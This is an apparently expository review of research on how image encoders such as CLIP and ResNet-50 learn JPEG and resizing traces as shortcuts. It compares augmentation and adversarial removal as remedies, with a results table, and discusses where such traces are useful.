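The LAION experiments are closer to how CLIP was trained than the ImageNet ones, but less tightly controlled. Each subset contained different photographs, so the subsets could have differed in other ways, although their mix of topics was similar. The training runs were also small, processing 320 picture-text pairs at a time, compared with about 32,000 in the standard settings for OpenCLIP, the open version of CLIP.

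CLIP and SigLIP were trained on private image collections, so nobody outside the companies that trained them can measure the link in that data. The claim that these encoders learned traces as shortcuts is therefore a plausible inference from experiments on other data.

SigLIP's results are hard to explain simply. Like CLIP, it learned from image-text pairs without heavily altering the images, but Ramos and colleagues found that its embeddings contain less information about JPEG settings. Perhaps JPEG settings were less strongly linked to image content in its training data, but no public measurement exists to check this.

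In the follow-up, researchers also trained networks on images that Stable Diffusion had generated for ImageNet's categories, all saved at one high JPEG quality. A linear classifier using these networks' features could still identify the JPEG setting of test pictures 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and resizing 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3%.

The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion reproduces the traces in its training photographs, including the link between those traces and the subject. Grommelt and colleagues suspected something similar, since generators can reproduce JPEG artefacts. A simpler possibility is that networks retain some sensitivity to compression even when it has no link to the subject, because the filters that detect fur and edges also respond to it. Measuring whether the traces in the generated pictures differ between categories could help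 separate these explanations.

### Augmentation during training

One remedy is augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random. Blurring some pictures, changing their colours or turning them grey makes faint traces less reliable guides to the label. Self-supervised training usually includes such changes, which may be why self-supervised encoders retain fewer traces. These encoders can still pick up traces because they learn to match altered versions of the same file, which may still share its traces.

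Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without random blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, both from scratch and starting from an existing encoder. These augmentations made processing traces much harder for a linear classifier to detect and greatly reduced their effect on nearest-neighbour predictions. Camera traces also became harder to detect, but less consistently.

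*Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) found that augmentation added almost no computation to CLIP training and improved accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects. However, when training passed through the data only once, augmentation lowered accuracy on categories the model hadn't been specifically trained on. This matters because training on very large collections often involves few passes.

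Training on blurred images also has a drawback for tasks that depend on fine detail, which ImageNet's average accuracy may not reveal. The network learns to manage without that detail, whether it is a compression trace or a calcium speck on a mammogram. Training on greyscale images has the same drawback for tasks that depend on colour.

### Adversarial removal after training

The follow-up also tried to remove traces from encoders that had already been trained. The method adds one linear layer after the frozen encoder and alternates between two steps:

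1. Train a separate predictor to read the JPEG setting from the new layer's output.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and adjust the new layer until the predictor gives every setting the same probability. The adjustment also pushes apart pictures that share a setting, while keeping each embedding close to its original value.

The researchers repeated the two steps ten times. The method is called adversarial because the predictor and the new layer are trained with opposite objectives. The table compares both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The disturbance scores measure how much a trace affects object recognition, so lower scores are better.

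| Remedy | JPEG setting read correctly | Disturbance from JPEG | Disturbance from resizing | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 76.5% |

Adversarial removal cut the disturbance from JPEG by 70%, but a linear classifier could still identify the JPEG setting at almost twice the rate of guessing. A trace can evidently remain detectable after it has lost most of its influence on predictions. The removal used only JPEG labels but also reduced the disturbance from resizing.

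Each remedy lowered object recognition accuracy by about one percentage point, and the two together lowered it by 1.7. For large existing encoders, adversarial removal left this accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. It also improved accuracy on several harder versions of ImageNet, mainly for the encoders that had been most sensitive to traces, but sometimes reduced it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

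Augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy on line drawings from 26.4% to 30.0%. The researchers attribute such gains to the encoder relying less on traces, but training on grey pictures could by itself improve accuracy on drawings. The gains from adversarial removal are better evidence for their explanation, because that method doesn't train the encoder on any new kinds of picture.

### When the traces are useful

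Some applications depend on the information that these remedies remove. *HIFC-IQA* (2026) uses processing traces in embeddings to judge image quality. The follow-up found that networks trained with a strong JPEG link were also better at detecting AI-generated images. The networks may have become more sensitive to faint marks left by generators, or they may have detected differences in file history between the real and generated test images, a flaw that also affected GenImage.

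A re-encoding test can check for compression traces only if it changes the pixels. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) re-saved pictures as PNG files, found that their CLIP embeddings stayed the same, and ruled out compression artefacts as the reason CLIP separates human and AI-generated images. But PNG is lossless, so the re-saved pictures kept any traces of earlier JPEG compression, and their embeddings would have stayed the same however sensitive CLIP was to compression. Saving both groups as JPEGs at several quality settings would have tested whether compression artefacts explain the separation.
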